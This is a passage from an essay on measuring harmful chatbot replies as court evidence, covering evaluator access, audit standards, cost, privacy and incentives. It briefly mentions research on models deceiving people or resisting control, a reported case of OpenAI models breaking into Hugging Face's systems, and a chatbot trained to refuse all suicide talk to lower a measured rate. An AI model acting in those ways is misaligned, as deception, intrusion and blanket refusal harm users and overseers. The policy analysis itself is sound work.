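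The pilots by Apollo Research and Transluce examine whether models deceive people or resist control, so neither will produce a self-harm rate. But evaluators who already know a company's systems could run the protocol faster than outsiders. The court would have to replace the redaction terms with a confidentiality order that lets the judge and both sides' experts see everything and allows redactions only in the public copy. Someone from the evaluator would also have to testify, since a party usually can't give the jury a report without a witness.

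Inside access doesn't guarantee enough data either. When the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, they could not query the model involved. According to Charnock and colleagues, the groups had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

### Published standards

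Most proposals for independent evaluations concern access and independence. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. A company could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published a standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its work. These recommendations and the standard would help a judge assess an evaluator's independence, but an independent evaluator could still calculate a rate with the wrong denominator.

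*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles, published in September 2026, include time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. In a lawsuit, the company should save the faulty version before fixing it, so that the repair doesn't destroy the evidence.

Some laws now require measurement or audits. Illinois requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules on catastrophic risk. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, as passed, requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation and, starting in July 2027, to report how often they referred users to crisis services. Referral counts would help check the denominator of a rate, but a company could refer every user to a hotline and still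 give some of them harmful replies.

The draft note to the proposed Rule 707, which emphasizes validation in similar circumstances, is still the closest thing to a standard for evidence in court. It covers the software that labels replies but not the choice of population or the handling of deleted logs. A professional body could address both in a model protocol that judges adapt to each case.

### Objections

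The $390,000 cost of reading is modest for a state's case, although a company may call it disproportionate, as it would be for one small claim. Levy reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. The parties could also stop early if the result were clear, provided that the protocol set the stopping rule in advance. For example, if the estimated rate from the first half of the sample had been 8%, nobody would need to read the second half.

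Privacy is a stronger objection, because reviewers would read some of the most intimate things people type, without their consent. The design limits this intrusion but can't eliminate it. Reviewers would have access to 31,400 conversations rather than millions, and most of those are ordinary chats that a reviewer skims for half a minute. A judge might reasonably require the company to tell users that a court-supervised study may include their conversations, but some users would then delete their conversations, which would worsen the deletion bias.

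Companies could also game the measurement. Past logs are hard to manipulate once the fingerprints exist, but a company that expects another evaluation could influence future logs by training its chatbot to refuse any discussion of suicide. The measured rate would fall, and people in crisis would get a refusal instead of help. Reviewers should therefore count abrupt refusals as a separate category. If supervision continues after a judgment, the expert could choose the sampled weeks at random and tell the company only afterwards.

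The hardest objection is that companies may stop measuring. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning could help plaintiffs prove what the company knew, while a company that never measured this has no such figure to disclose. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments can expose well-intentioned developers to legal risk while shielding those that refuse. They cite a court order that made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops plaintiffs from using a later safety fix to prove negligence or a defect, but most courts still let them use the tests that led to the fix.

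Lawmakers could keep such results secret, which would encourage testing but deprive injured users of evidence. A better law would require every large chatbot company to measure its rate of harmful replies, so that none gains by refusing, and would reduce penalties for companies that publish bad results and act on them promptly. Refusing to measure already carries some legal risk. If a chatbot company received warnings about suicidal users and never counted the harmful replies those users got, a jury could find it careless, as the courts found RBS in the mortgage case.
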